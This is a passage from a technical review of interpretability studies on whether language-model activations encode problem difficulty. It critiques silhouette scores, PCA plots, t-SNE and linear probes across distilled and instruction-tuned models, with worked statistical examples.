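Yang and colleagues describe the clusters in the instruction-tuned models as growing clearer with depth. In the distilled models, they see a well-defined pattern in the early layers that then blurs increasingly. The distilled 7B model changes most, from the highest early score of the four models to the lowest score in the table.

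The plots also differ in how the puzzles spread along PC2. In the instruction-tuned models, the puzzles lie fairly evenly on both sides of zero. In the distilled models, the side with the easy puzzles gets wider in deeper layers. By layer 27 of the distilled 7B model, the puzzles extend much farther in the positive direction than in the negative, and more of the hard puzzles lie on the same side as the easy ones. Puzzles at levels 3 and 4 are also more spread out than in the instruction-tuned model.

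Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the distilled models distinguish easy problems from hard ones in early layers, but that in deeper layers "simpler problems tend to be perceived as more complex" and harder ones as simpler. They suggest this as an explanation for overthinking, in which a model writes pages of reasoning about easy problems.

They also suggest that making hard problems look simpler may protect the models from "reasoning collapse", in which a model drifts into another language or repeats itself until it runs out of space. On 200 test puzzles per level, the distilled models almost never mixed languages or got stuck in reasoning loops. They repeated words more often than the instruction-tuned models on easy puzzles, but above level 5 they gradually came to repeat them less often. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, because they don't link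 a puzzle's position on PC2 to how the model then answers it.

### How much separation is a score of 0.01?

The best silhouette in the table, 0.0103, is weak evidence for a clear cluster. If there were only two difficulty levels, each normally distributed along PC2 with the same standard deviation, this score would mean that their averages were about 0.23 standard deviations apart. A random puzzle from the higher group would then lie further along the axis than a random puzzle from the lower group about 56% of the time, where 50% means no separation. This conversion does not hold for more than two levels, because ordered levels that overlap can score near zero or below.

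Yang and colleagues describe the plots in stronger terms than the scores support. They call the early pattern in both distilled models well defined, but the 1.5B model scores −0.0053 there, only 0.005 above the starting score of its instruction-tuned counterpart, whose clusters had supposedly not yet formed.

The larger fall, to −0.045, does not necessarily mean that the levels have mixed. If five levels have the same average position and spread on PC2, and each contains many puzzles, the silhouette is about 0. If the easiest level then spreads twice as widely as the other four, with all the averages unchanged, the silhouette drops to about −0.05, because most of the easy puzzles are now closer, on average, to the puzzles in the compact levels than to each other. The activations now hold more information about difficulty, however, because a puzzle far from the centre is probably an easy one.

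That is close to what Yang and colleagues describe in the distilled 7B model, where the easy puzzles cover a wider range. We can't tell whether it explains the score without the average and spread of each level at each layer, which would show whether the levels have merged or only changed shape.

Yang and colleagues do not report confidence intervals for the scores or compare them with scores from shuffled labels. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, ran such a comparison on eight models, including three of the DeepSeek distilled models and three Qwen2.5-Instruct models. They summarised each model's internal activity while it wrote out a solution, clustered the summaries, and compared each silhouette score with the scores of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The models' scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.323,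 and each was higher than the scores of all 200 random groupings.

This test is lenient because the groups came from the data themselves, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the difficulty table. Still, the lowest score Goudarzi and colleagues found is about twelve times the highest in that table. Their clusters mostly reflected the method of solution, such as checking cases one by one. Two AI judges found a shared method in 77% to 82% of the clusters, compared with 6% to 11% of control groups drawn from other clusters. If method affects the activations this strongly, puzzles of different sizes that call for the same method may have similar activations, regardless of what the model represents about their difficulty.

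Even a convincing shuffle test wouldn't show that the clusters reflect difficulty. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes classified problems as deductive, inductive or abductive from a model's activations. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose steadily with depth, and reached 100% at layer 32 of 41. A permutation test gave p < 0.0002, and a plot showed three clean clusters, but the format of the problems explained all of these results. Clusters that sharpen with depth, as in the instruction-tuned models, can therefore come from how a problem is written.

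Format could matter in the difficulty plots too, because Knights and Knaves puzzles are short stories about people and Countdown puzzles are lists of numbers. The plots' caption doesn't name the task. If Yang and colleagues scored the two families together, level 3 would contain both three-person stories and three-number lists, and the difference in format would lower the score. If they scored the families separately, each of the four models would need a score for each family.

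### Different layers, different models

Yang and colleagues' results for the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable, because they report the best layer for the instruction-tuned models but layer 27 for the distilled models, which is the last of 28 if the count starts at zero. The instruction-tuned clusters score highest at layer 22 and may well have blurred towards the end, but their scores at layer 27 aren't in the text. A fair comparison would use the same layer in both models or, better, the scores at every layer.

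Picking the peak layer also makes the instruction-tuned models look better than they are. Both peak at the same layer, which is some reassurance, but they share a family and a training recipe and were given the same puzzles, so they could easily share the same quirks.

Both scored pairs come from Qwen2.5-Math. Scoring the other two pairs, based on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, would show whether the contrast holds in a larger model and in one from a different company. The Llama pair would be especially useful because Qwen2.5 models have unusually large activation values that can distort PCA.

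The pairs also cannot show which kind of training caused the difference. Instruction tuning may have created clusters that the base model lacked, or distillation, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as two to three passes of fine-tuning over 800,000 examples, may have blurred clusters that the base model had.

Plots of the base models would help decide between these possibilities. A base model may not follow the question, but that matters much less for an activation at the end of the prompt, because researchers can read it before the model has to answer anything.

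### The last token and the next word

"Last token position" could mean the last token of the prompt, which is the usual choice in work on difficulty, or the last token of the model's response. Yang and colleagues write that they "run" the models on the puzzles, which would fit either. They borrowed their method from Panickssery and colleagues, who read the activation at an answer letter they had filled in themselves, so the method doesn't show which meaning is intended.

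If the activations come from the last prompt token, the final layers have to predict the first word of the response, and in distilled models that word hardly varies. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of how models start to reason, found that reasoning models commonly open with "Okay" or "Alright", as do the texts used to train them. The opening word can also affect accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 83.2% of a set of mathematics problems when made to skip its usual reasoning. Adding "Okay" to the start of its answer raised this to 92.3%, close to the 94.6% it reached with normal reasoning.

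A distilled model therefore predicts almost the same next word for an easy and a hard puzzle, and its last layers may look blurred for that reason alone. An instruction-tuned model starts on the solution at once, so its next word may depend more on the puzzle's details. This explanation is speculative. Shrinking all the differences between puzzles equally would not change the silhouette score, because the score is a ratio of distances. PC2 would have to stop tracking difficulty because of the choice of opening word, for example by separating puzzles that lead to "Okay" from those that lead to "Alright" instead.

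This explanation predicts that the score falls mainly in the last few layers. A steady decline from the early layers onwards would count against it. The text gives scores for each distilled model only at layers 2 and 27, and these fit both patterns.

If Yang and colleagues instead used the last token of the response, the length of the response becomes a serious problem, since distilled models write far more than instruction-tuned ones and write most about hard puzzles. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, showed how much this can matter. They followed the activation at one layer from token to token as a model wrote, and measured how direct its path was:

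$$D = \frac{\text{distance from first activation to last}}{\text{total length of the path}}$$

A value of 1 would be a straight line. After adjusting for the number of tokens, Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder problems had more direct paths. The raw data showed the opposite, but harder problems also had longer responses, and a path with more steps tends to be less direct whatever the model is doing. The reversal appeared in programming, mathematics and logic problems. A plot of final response tokens could be just as misleading without such an adjustment.

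### From blurred clusters to a change in perception

In two distilled models, the difficulty levels form less compact groups along PC2 at layer 27 than at layer 2. In two instruction-tuned models, they form slightly more compact groups at layer 22 than near the start. These measurements are far from enough to conclude that distilled models come to treat easy problems as hard.

To show such a change, a researcher would need an axis that means the same thing at both layers, for instance a direction that predicts the difficulty of new puzzles at each layer. The researcher would then need to show that easy puzzles move towards the hard end of that axis. PC2 can't serve as the axis because it is a different direction at each layer. A falling score could also mean that the easy or hard puzzles moved, that the puzzles at one difficulty level became more spread out, or that difficulty shifted to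 another component.

The lopsided plots are inconclusive, because a handful of prompts with unusually large activations could produce that shape. Centring makes the average position on each component zero, so a long positive side usually means that a few puzzles lie far out in the positive direction and many lie a little way out in the negative direction.

Any clusters at layer 2 are weak evidence that distilled models recognise difficulty early. The model has applied only two or three rounds of attention by then, which leaves little room to work out how hard a logic puzzle is but is enough to pick up simple features, such as the number of names or the length of the prompt, which grows with puzzle size. The clusters more plausibly reflect those features.

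There is also evidence against the broader story in the same paper. Yang and colleagues compared how likely each model was to begin a sentence with a conversational word, such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and how likely it was to begin with a word like "Calculate" or "First". With $P_A$ for the total probability of the conversational words and $P_R$ for the others, their measure is

$$\text{RASM} = \log\frac{P_A + \epsilon}{P_R + \epsilon}$$

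where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Above zero, the conversational words are more likely. The average rose with difficulty in both kinds of model. In the instruction-tuned models it always stayed below zero, while in the distilled models it rose more steeply and eventually passed zero. The distilled models' writing therefore depended more on difficulty, which is hard to square with the idea that they had come to see easy and hard puzzles as alike. It doesn't prove that the information was present at the last prompt token, since a model can also discover that a puzzle is hard while working on it.

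Yang and colleagues' use of the word "aha" is also confusing. They apply it to a whole class of models, then attribute the blurring of the clusters to the "aha moment". If the activations come from the end of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so no such moment can have occurred.

Real changes of strategy also seem to be rare. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o flag responses in which the model abandoned one approach for another. It flagged 6.31% of more than a million responses. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% of the time when it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 changed approach in at most 0.6% of its responses on a standard set of mathematics problems.

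d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only changes that the model put into words, so the true rates may be higher, and they didn't test the distilled models. But an event this uncommon is a poor explanation for a pattern across a whole set of puzzles. Training on long reasoning traces is a better candidate, since it affects every response.

### Later tests of reasoning models

The closest study to a replication is by Gjølbye and colleagues, who used probes instead of clusters. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems each from programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which involves deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Three of the reasoning models, the distilled Qwen 7B and 14B and the distilled Llama 8B, also appear in the clustering study. They derived difficulty labels by fitting an item response theory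 model to the results of 32 language models.

They compare the distilled 7B model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so extra mathematics training could explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the mathematics version for both sides of that pair.

Gjølbye and colleagues looked for difficulty in the activation at the final prompt token and in the path of the activations while the model wrote its solution. Reasoning models differed most clearly from the others in the path, on programming problems. After they adjusted for length, the typical correlation between difficulty and the path's directness was 0.41 in the reasoning models and −0.04 in the others. The difference was much smaller in mathematics (0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent on satisfiability problems (0.26 and 0.24).

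On programming problems, reasoning training was associated with a closer link between difficulty and the model's internal activity. Linear probes at the final prompt token did not reproduce this difference, so the change was not simply in how well a linear probe could predict difficulty before the answer began. The closer link doesn't contradict the silhouette scores, which measure something different on other problems, but it doesn't support a general loss of difficulty information.

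*When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) provides some independent evidence for difficulty clusters in the early layers of a reasoning model. It applied PCA to attention distributions, which record how much each token draws on the others, at the eighth layer of Qwen3-32B. The distributions grouped coarsely by the difficulty of the dataset. Since each difficulty level came from a different dataset, the grouping may reflect topic or wording instead.

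The same paper tracked how well two modes of thinking separated across the layers of several reasoning models. The separation became clear within the first 5 to 10 layers and then persisted. So reasoning models preserve at least some early distinctions in later layers, although two modes of thinking probably differ more than a four-person and a six-person puzzle do.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) challenges the blurring more directly. It trained probes on the activations of four reasoning models, and they could predict difficulty at every layer, including the late ones. But the probes needed many directions at once, while a silhouette score on PC2 uses only one.

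## Why a readable difficulty direction can be missing from the plot

Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of mathematics problems barely separate the difficulty levels, yet a linear probe on the same last-token activations ranks the problems well. These results are compatible because activations can vary too little along a direction for it to appear in the plot, even if that direction predicts difficulty almost perfectly.

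### The same problems, plotted and probed

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the DeepMath problems, which run from difficulty level 3 to level 9. They reduced each problem's last-token activation to two dimensions and plotted it as a dot coloured by level. They made these plots for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a model trained with TokenSkip, a method that shortens a model's output by pruning tokens. The levels are hard to tell apart in all three plots, though the difficult problems seem to gather in the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct plot, without a clear boundary. Lee and colleagues don't name the method they used to reduce the activations, so the explanation below, which assumes PCA, is likely but not certain.

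The linear probe predicts difficulty from the final-layer activation, and its predictions follow the labels closely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average prediction is 2.7 for level 3 problems, 5.0 for level 5, 6.8 for level 7 and 9.6 for level 9. The Spearman correlation between prediction and label is 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for the distilled model and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation shrinks considerably when Lee and colleagues control for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its next token.

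A single dimension can show difficulty clearly if it is the right one. The probe outputs one number, the activation's position along one direction, and a plot with that number on its horizontal axis would show the levels in order. Their conclusion that difficulty is "high-dimensional linear" and that a low-dimensional picture can't show it clearly is misleading in this respect.

### How other variation hides a clear gap

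Two formulas show how far variance and predictability can come apart. Take equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Let $w$ be the direction from the average easy activation to the average hard one, with length 1, and let $\delta$ be the distance between the two averages. Within each group, suppose that positions along $w$ follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Measured from the overall average, a problem's position is

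$$z = \pm\frac{\delta}{2} + e$$

with a plus for hard problems, a minus for easy ones, and $e$ for the variation within the group. The two terms are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(z) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

For the AUROC, draw one hard and one easy problem at random. The difference between their positions has mean $\delta$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, so the hard problem lies further along with probability

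$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The AUROC depends only on the gap and the noise along $w$. Whether $w$ appears in a PCA plot also depends on how much the activations vary in every other direction.

Suppose $\delta = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the activations also vary along three directions unrelated to difficulty, with variances of 25, 16 and 9. These might reflect topic, wording and prompt length. The variance along $w$ is $1 + 9/4 = 3.25$, so $w$ is only the fourth principal component. A plot of PC1 and PC2 keeps 77% of the total variance but contains no information about difficulty. A probe along $w$ still has an AUROC of $\Phi(2.12)$, or 0.98.

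Computing the silhouette in all four dimensions hardly helps. The root-mean-square distance, which is easier to calculate than the plain average, is $\sqrt{2(25+16+9+1)} = \sqrt{102}$, or about 10.1, between two problems from the same group and $\sqrt{102 + 9}$, or about 10.5, between two from different groups. The silhouette is therefore about 0.04, compared with 0.57 along $w$ alone.

In this example, the Spearman correlation between position along $w$ and group is 0.84, within the range that Lee and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because DeepMath has many difficulty levels and the example has two, but it shows that a probe can perform as well as theirs even when difficulty is not among the top components.

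Widening the gap while leaving everything else unchanged shows when the groups become visible:

| Gap $\delta$ | Variance along $w$ | Place among the components | AUROC | Silhouette, all four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4th | 0.76 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 4th | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 10 | 3rd | >0.999 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 17 | 2nd | >0.999 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 26 | 1st | >0.999 | 0.29 |

At a gap of 6, the probe ranks fewer than one pair in 10,000 in the wrong order, but a two-dimensional plot still doesn't show difficulty.

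The difficulty direction is even easier to miss when the groups differ in size, because the gap between their averages then adds less variance. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) shows that a gap of $\delta$ adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance when a share $p$ of the items belongs to one group, which comes to $\delta^2/4$ for equal groups. If only 8% of the problems are easy, a gap of 3 adds 0.66 instead of 2.25, while the AUROC stays at 0.98. DeepMath has about this imbalance, since 8,000 of its 103,000 problems come from the easier collection that He and colleagues added. The sparse PCA paper also proves that PC1 turns towards the line between the two averages as the squared gap becomes large compared with the greatest variance within either group.

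Real data can fail to meet that condition. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) applied PCA to the activity of 12,582 genes in 44 samples from two kinds of leukaemia. The sign of PC2 separated the two kinds perfectly. PC1 probably reflected variation within one kind, which was larger than the difference between the two. A plot of both components would still have shown the groups, but a score on PC1 alone would not have separated them.

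The useful direction can also have very little variance. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) discusses a simulation that Chang published in 1983, with two groups and 15 variables. The first two components show no clusters, and separating the groups requires both the first and the last. A linear probe can combine those two, but a researcher who looks only at the leading components would miss the groups.

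Such a direction can sometimes be found without labels. In a simulation in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021), PC1 held no information about which of two groups a point belonged to. Four other methods, which look for directions where the points have an unusual distribution instead of a large variance, came close to the best separating direction without using the labels. They might be worth trying on activations from easy and hard problems, although a gradual progression from easy to hard would be harder for them to detect than two distinct groups.

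One would expect activations on DeepMath to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Its topics range from prealgebra and plane geometry to group theory and differential equations, and its problems come from several sources. The final layer, which Lee and colleagues probe, also has to hold information about the model's next word. One could easily check whether this unrelated variation accounts for the plots by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variances of PC1 and PC2.

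### What a probe can find in noise

A probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels. The simplest probe, the difference in means, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each of an activation's $d$ coordinates is independent noise with variance 1, and that half of $N$ problems get the label "hard" at random. The averages of the two groups will differ slightly in every coordinate, and over all the coordinates these differences add up to a distance of about

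$$\delta_{\text{chance}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

With 3,584 coordinates and 500 problems, the distance is 5.4, which is larger than the real gap in the worked example. On the problems used to find it, this direction has an AUROC above 0.999. On new problems it does no better than guessing. The table gives the AUROC for this case and for a real gap of 3 along one direction with the same noise:

| Training problems | No real gap, training problems | No real gap, new problems | Real gap of 3, training problems | Real gap of 3, new problems |
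|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | >0.99 | 0.50 | >0.99 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 500 problems, the scores on new problems show whether there is a real difference, but the training scores do not. Even the scores on new problems understate the difference, because a direction estimated from so few problems is mostly noise. In a real model the coordinates are correlated, which leaves fewer independent directions, so the effect is probably smaller than in the table.

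PCA can't overfit the labels as a probe can, because it never uses them. Clusters in a PCA plot therefore need fewer checks against chance than a probe's training score does. However, a lack of clusters is only weak evidence that a probe would fail to find a difficulty direction.

Lee and colleagues did test their probe on new problems. On a DeepMath test set, its predictions separated the levels clearly, apart from some stray values. It also gave lower scores to the primary-school problems in GSM8K, which is correct, although that dataset has no difficulty labels to compare with. The most demanding test was on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, with no retraining:

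| Model | Spearman, DeepMath | Spearman, MATH | AUROC, MATH levels 4–5 against 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

In all three models, the average prediction rises with each MATH difficulty level, so the probes learned something that carries over from DeepMath. But the correlations are much lower than on DeepMath, and the distilled model goes from best to worst. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation compresses the variation related to difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with the distilled model's score of 0.87 on DeepMath, which compression should also have lowered. Its probe may instead depend more on features peculiar to DeepMath, where many of the easier problems come from a separate source. Testing on new DeepMath problems guards against fitting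 noise but wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the new problems share those features.

### A t-SNE plot that separates easy from hard

Easy and hard questions sometimes separate in two dimensions. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plotted last-layer activations on MMBench, a set of questions about images, for two models that accept both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL3-8B. A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three independent attempts, and as hard otherwise. This criterion is strict, since a question that the model gets right 80% of the time counts as easy only about half the time. Easy and hard questions occupied clearly different regions of the plot.

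Zhu and colleagues made the plot with t-SNE, which works quite differently from PCA. As van der Maaten and Hinton explained in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), PCA concentrates on keeping dissimilar points far apart, while t-SNE concentrates on keeping similar points close together. It first converts the distances between activations into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

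This is the probability of choosing point $j$ as a neighbour of point $i$ when nearby points are more likely to be chosen. The method adjusts $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity and typically set between 5 and 50. It then computes similar probabilities from positions on a two-dimensional map and moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. The penalty is large for placing close neighbours far apart on the map and small for placing distant points close together. The axes have no meaning of their own, so no direction can be read from the map.

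In the worked example with a gap of 3, t-SNE could show the difference in difficulty that PCA misses. Two problems that lie close together in all four dimensions usually have the same difficulty, because the gap is wide compared with the noise along $w$. If there are enough problems for each one to have close neighbours, t-SNE will tend to place problems of the same difficulty near each other.

But a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how strong the separation is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the output unchanged. In the formula above, this multiplies every term in the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. If squared distances are about 2 within each of two groups and 11 between them, as along $w$ in the example, the silhouette is 0.57. Adding 1,000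 to every squared distance lowers the silhouette to about 0.004 but doesn't change the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero.

t-SNE effectively removes independent noise in thousands of coordinates, because such noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. A t-SNE plot can therefore show difficulty clearly even when silhouettes in the full space are near zero, such as the 0.04 in the worked example.

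t-SNE can also hide strong clusters, even with careful tuning, as Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) show with real datasets in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in 2,000 dimensions that formed two clusters, and broke up the clusters on the t-SNE map by adding a single point at the centre, which became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The same point affected PCA very differently. Outliers, by contrast, can dominate a PCA plot, while t-SNE tends to absorb them into the clusters, so a few prompts with very large activations would distort the two kinds of plot in different ways.

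### Predicting success before the answer

The better evidence from Zhu and colleagues is a test of whether the activations predict success on new questions. They treat the writing of an answer as a chain of states, where the state at each token is its last-layer activation, and define the value of a state as the expected quality of the finished answer:

$$V(s_t) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

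Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and the value at the final token is the quality score of the answer. They trained a small two-layer neural network to estimate $V$ at every token. The training makes each estimate agree with the discounted estimate for the next token, and makes the last estimate agree with the score. To predict difficulty, they apply the network to the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and take a low value to mean that the question is hard.

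Its AUROC varies a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | images | 94% | 91% |
| ScienceQA | science, with images | 93% | 92% |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | 86% | 86% |
| CommonsenseQA | text | 81% | 83% |
| StrategyQA | text | 73% | 71% |
| GSM8K | text | 67% | 68% |

On MMBench, Zhu and colleagues trained on half of the questions and tested on another 45%, so overfitting can't explain the score of 94.15%. A network trained on ScienceQA still reached 89% on MMBench. Asking Qwen2.5-VL whether a question was difficult gave 52%, barely better than guessing. The activations therefore held information about success that was missing from the model's yes-or-no answers.

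Lee and colleagues say their own plots differ because the inputs include images, and that the separation isn't visible when the input is only text. The table is consistent with that, but the datasets differ in other ways too. GSM8K contains only primary-school word problems, which are much alike. A broader dataset may include some types of question that a model usually gets right and others that it usually gets wrong. Easy and hard questions would then separate on the plot because the question types do. Colouring the MMBench plot by question type would show how much of the separation this explains.

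The labels also differ. GPT-4o assigned DeepMath's levels using a scale made for people, whereas Zhu and colleagues recorded whether the model itself succeeded. Their estimator is a nonlinear network trained on whole responses, so its 94% result doesn't show that a single linear direction would do as well.

### Reasoning and recall in a PCA plot

The groups can also be far enough apart for ordinary PCA to show them. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that require reasoning with questions that require recall. For each of four base models, they took the activation of the question's last token at a middle layer and projected it onto two principal components. Questions from six datasets fell into two regions that a straight line could largely separate. The reasoning questions included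 GSM8K and its translations, and the recall questions included Chinese humanities questions and PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things.

PC1 captured most of the gap between the two groups' averages. The derivation predicts this when the gap is large compared with the variation within each group, like the gap of 10 in the table. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

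The six datasets differ so much that they could separate for reasons unrelated to reasoning, but Hong and colleagues also included a more careful comparison. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning, then split the questions at 0.5. The two groups have the same format but still fall on different sides of the boundary. A question's position along the direction between the group averages also correlated well with its score, with Spearman coefficients of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B.

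The scoring instructions weaken this result because they add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation step. A question with numbers and one calculation therefore reaches 0.8 and counts as reasoning. Some of the separation may reflect only the presence of digits, which a model can detect without representing what kind of thinking a question needs.

Reasoning versus recall is not a scale of difficulty either, since an obscure fact may be harder for a model than a simple sum. GSM8K is in Hong and colleagues' reasoning group, but it scores as easier than DeepMath on Lee and colleagues' probe. DeepMath consists of mathematics problems with definite answers, most of which would probably count as reasoning too. A plot of DeepMath therefore has to separate easier from harder problems of the same broad kind, and the top components may capture differences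 in topic instead.

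## How the difficulty signal changes with depth and reasoning training

Reasoning training probably doesn't remove difficulty information from a model's deeper layers, even though Yang and colleagues found that difficulty clusters fade in distilled models. Linear probes usually predict difficulty better from middle layers than from early ones, lose little accuracy in later layers, and do about as well on distilled models as on instruction-tuned ones. However, one test by Lee and colleagues suggests that some of the information is lost.

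### Difficulty levels along one direction

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* whether a reasoning model's activations predict how long it will reason. They studied the distilled Qwen models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba. They gave the models problems from the MATH dataset and recorded activations at the opening "think" tag, before the first word of reasoning.

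At every layer they fitted a linear probe by Lasso regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_n \left(y_n - w \cdot h_n - b\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $y_n$ is the number of reasoning tokens the model wrote for problem $n$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits overfitting by pushing many of the weights to exactly zero. They trained on 90% of the problems and tested on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual length rose with layer depth and exceeded 0.8.

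The distilled Llama 8B model, added later, shows no such rise in its deeper layers. Its correlation stays between 0.842 and 0.848 from layer 25 to layer 30 of 32. The improvement may end before the last few layers, or it may occur only in the Qwen models.

Sheng and colleagues then compared the five MATH levels directly. At each layer they subtracted the average activation of the level 1 problems from that of each harder level:

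$$r_i = \mu_i - \mu_1 \quad \text{for } i = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

The four vectors point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.99 at the layer where they are most similar. The average over pairs stays above 0.9 at all layers of the Qwen-based models and approaches 1.0 in the last layers. Llama is again less consistent, and its average moves between 0.89 and 0.97 across layers 25 to 30 without a clear trend. The vectors also get longer as the difficulty level rises, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens.

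A cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems, because all four vectors subtract the same level 1 average. If the five averages were unrelated random points, the cosines would still be about 0.5, and anything unusual about level 1 problems would push them higher. The vectors' growing lengths help to rule this out, depending on how much they grow. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.99 and one is twice as long as the other, the step from the easier level to the harder one has a cosine of 0.96 with the shorter vector, so difficulty continues in nearly the same direction. If the longer vector is only 10% longer, that cosine is 0.50, and the step points in a quite different direction. Comparing the steps between successive levels would therefore be a better test.

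Qwen2.5 activations also have a few very large coordinates. One of these could dominate all four differences and bring every cosine close to 1. Standardizing the coordinates would prevent this.

Even so, this study includes the distilled 1.5B and 7B models whose clusters faded. The averages of their difficulty levels line up better in the late layers, where the silhouette scores are lowest. Both results can hold because an average doesn't measure how widely the problems scatter around it, and a silhouette score depends heavily on that scatter. But Sheng and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether reasoning training created this alignment, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

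### Which layer reads difficulty best

Going by each model's best probe, these had the three highest scores on each dataset among the 60 models that Lugoloobi and Russell tested. AMC refers to the competition problems with human success rates and Codeforces to problems from a programming-contest site:

| Dataset | Model | Best layer | Depth | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 38 of 80 | 48% | 0.88 |
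| AMC | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61 of 80 | 76% | 0.88 |
| AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 74 of 80 | 93% | 0.88 |
| Codeforces | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 42 of 80 | 53% | 0.81 |
| Codeforces | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41 of 80 | 51% | 0.80 |
| Codeforces | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 35 of 80 | 44% | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 38 of 80 | 48% | 0.56 |
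| GSM8K | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 0.55 |

The difficulty signal peaks near half depth in all the Llama-based models, but much later in the two Qwen models. Distillation hardly moves the peak in the 70B Llama model. On Codeforces, the peak is at layer 42 in the instruction-tuned version and layer 41 in the distilled version. On GSM8K, it is at layers 35 and 38, respectively.

Small differences between best layers mean little, because each best layer is picked from the scores of hundreds of probes, and neighbouring layers may have scored almost the same. The full curve of probe scores across layers is more informative. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gives such curves for a related property, whether a mathematics problem is solvable. Scores typically peak in the middle-to-late layers, at layer 16 in an 8B Llama model and layer 18 in a 4B Qwen model, and then level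 off or decline slightly.

Lee and colleagues place the signal in later layers. They measured how differently each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, responds to problems at levels 3 and 9 of DeepMath. The difference was small in early layers and clearest in the final layer. But they scored the heads along the direction their probe had found in the final layer. This method favours late layers, because a head in an early layer could respond strongly to difficulty along another direction and still score near zero.

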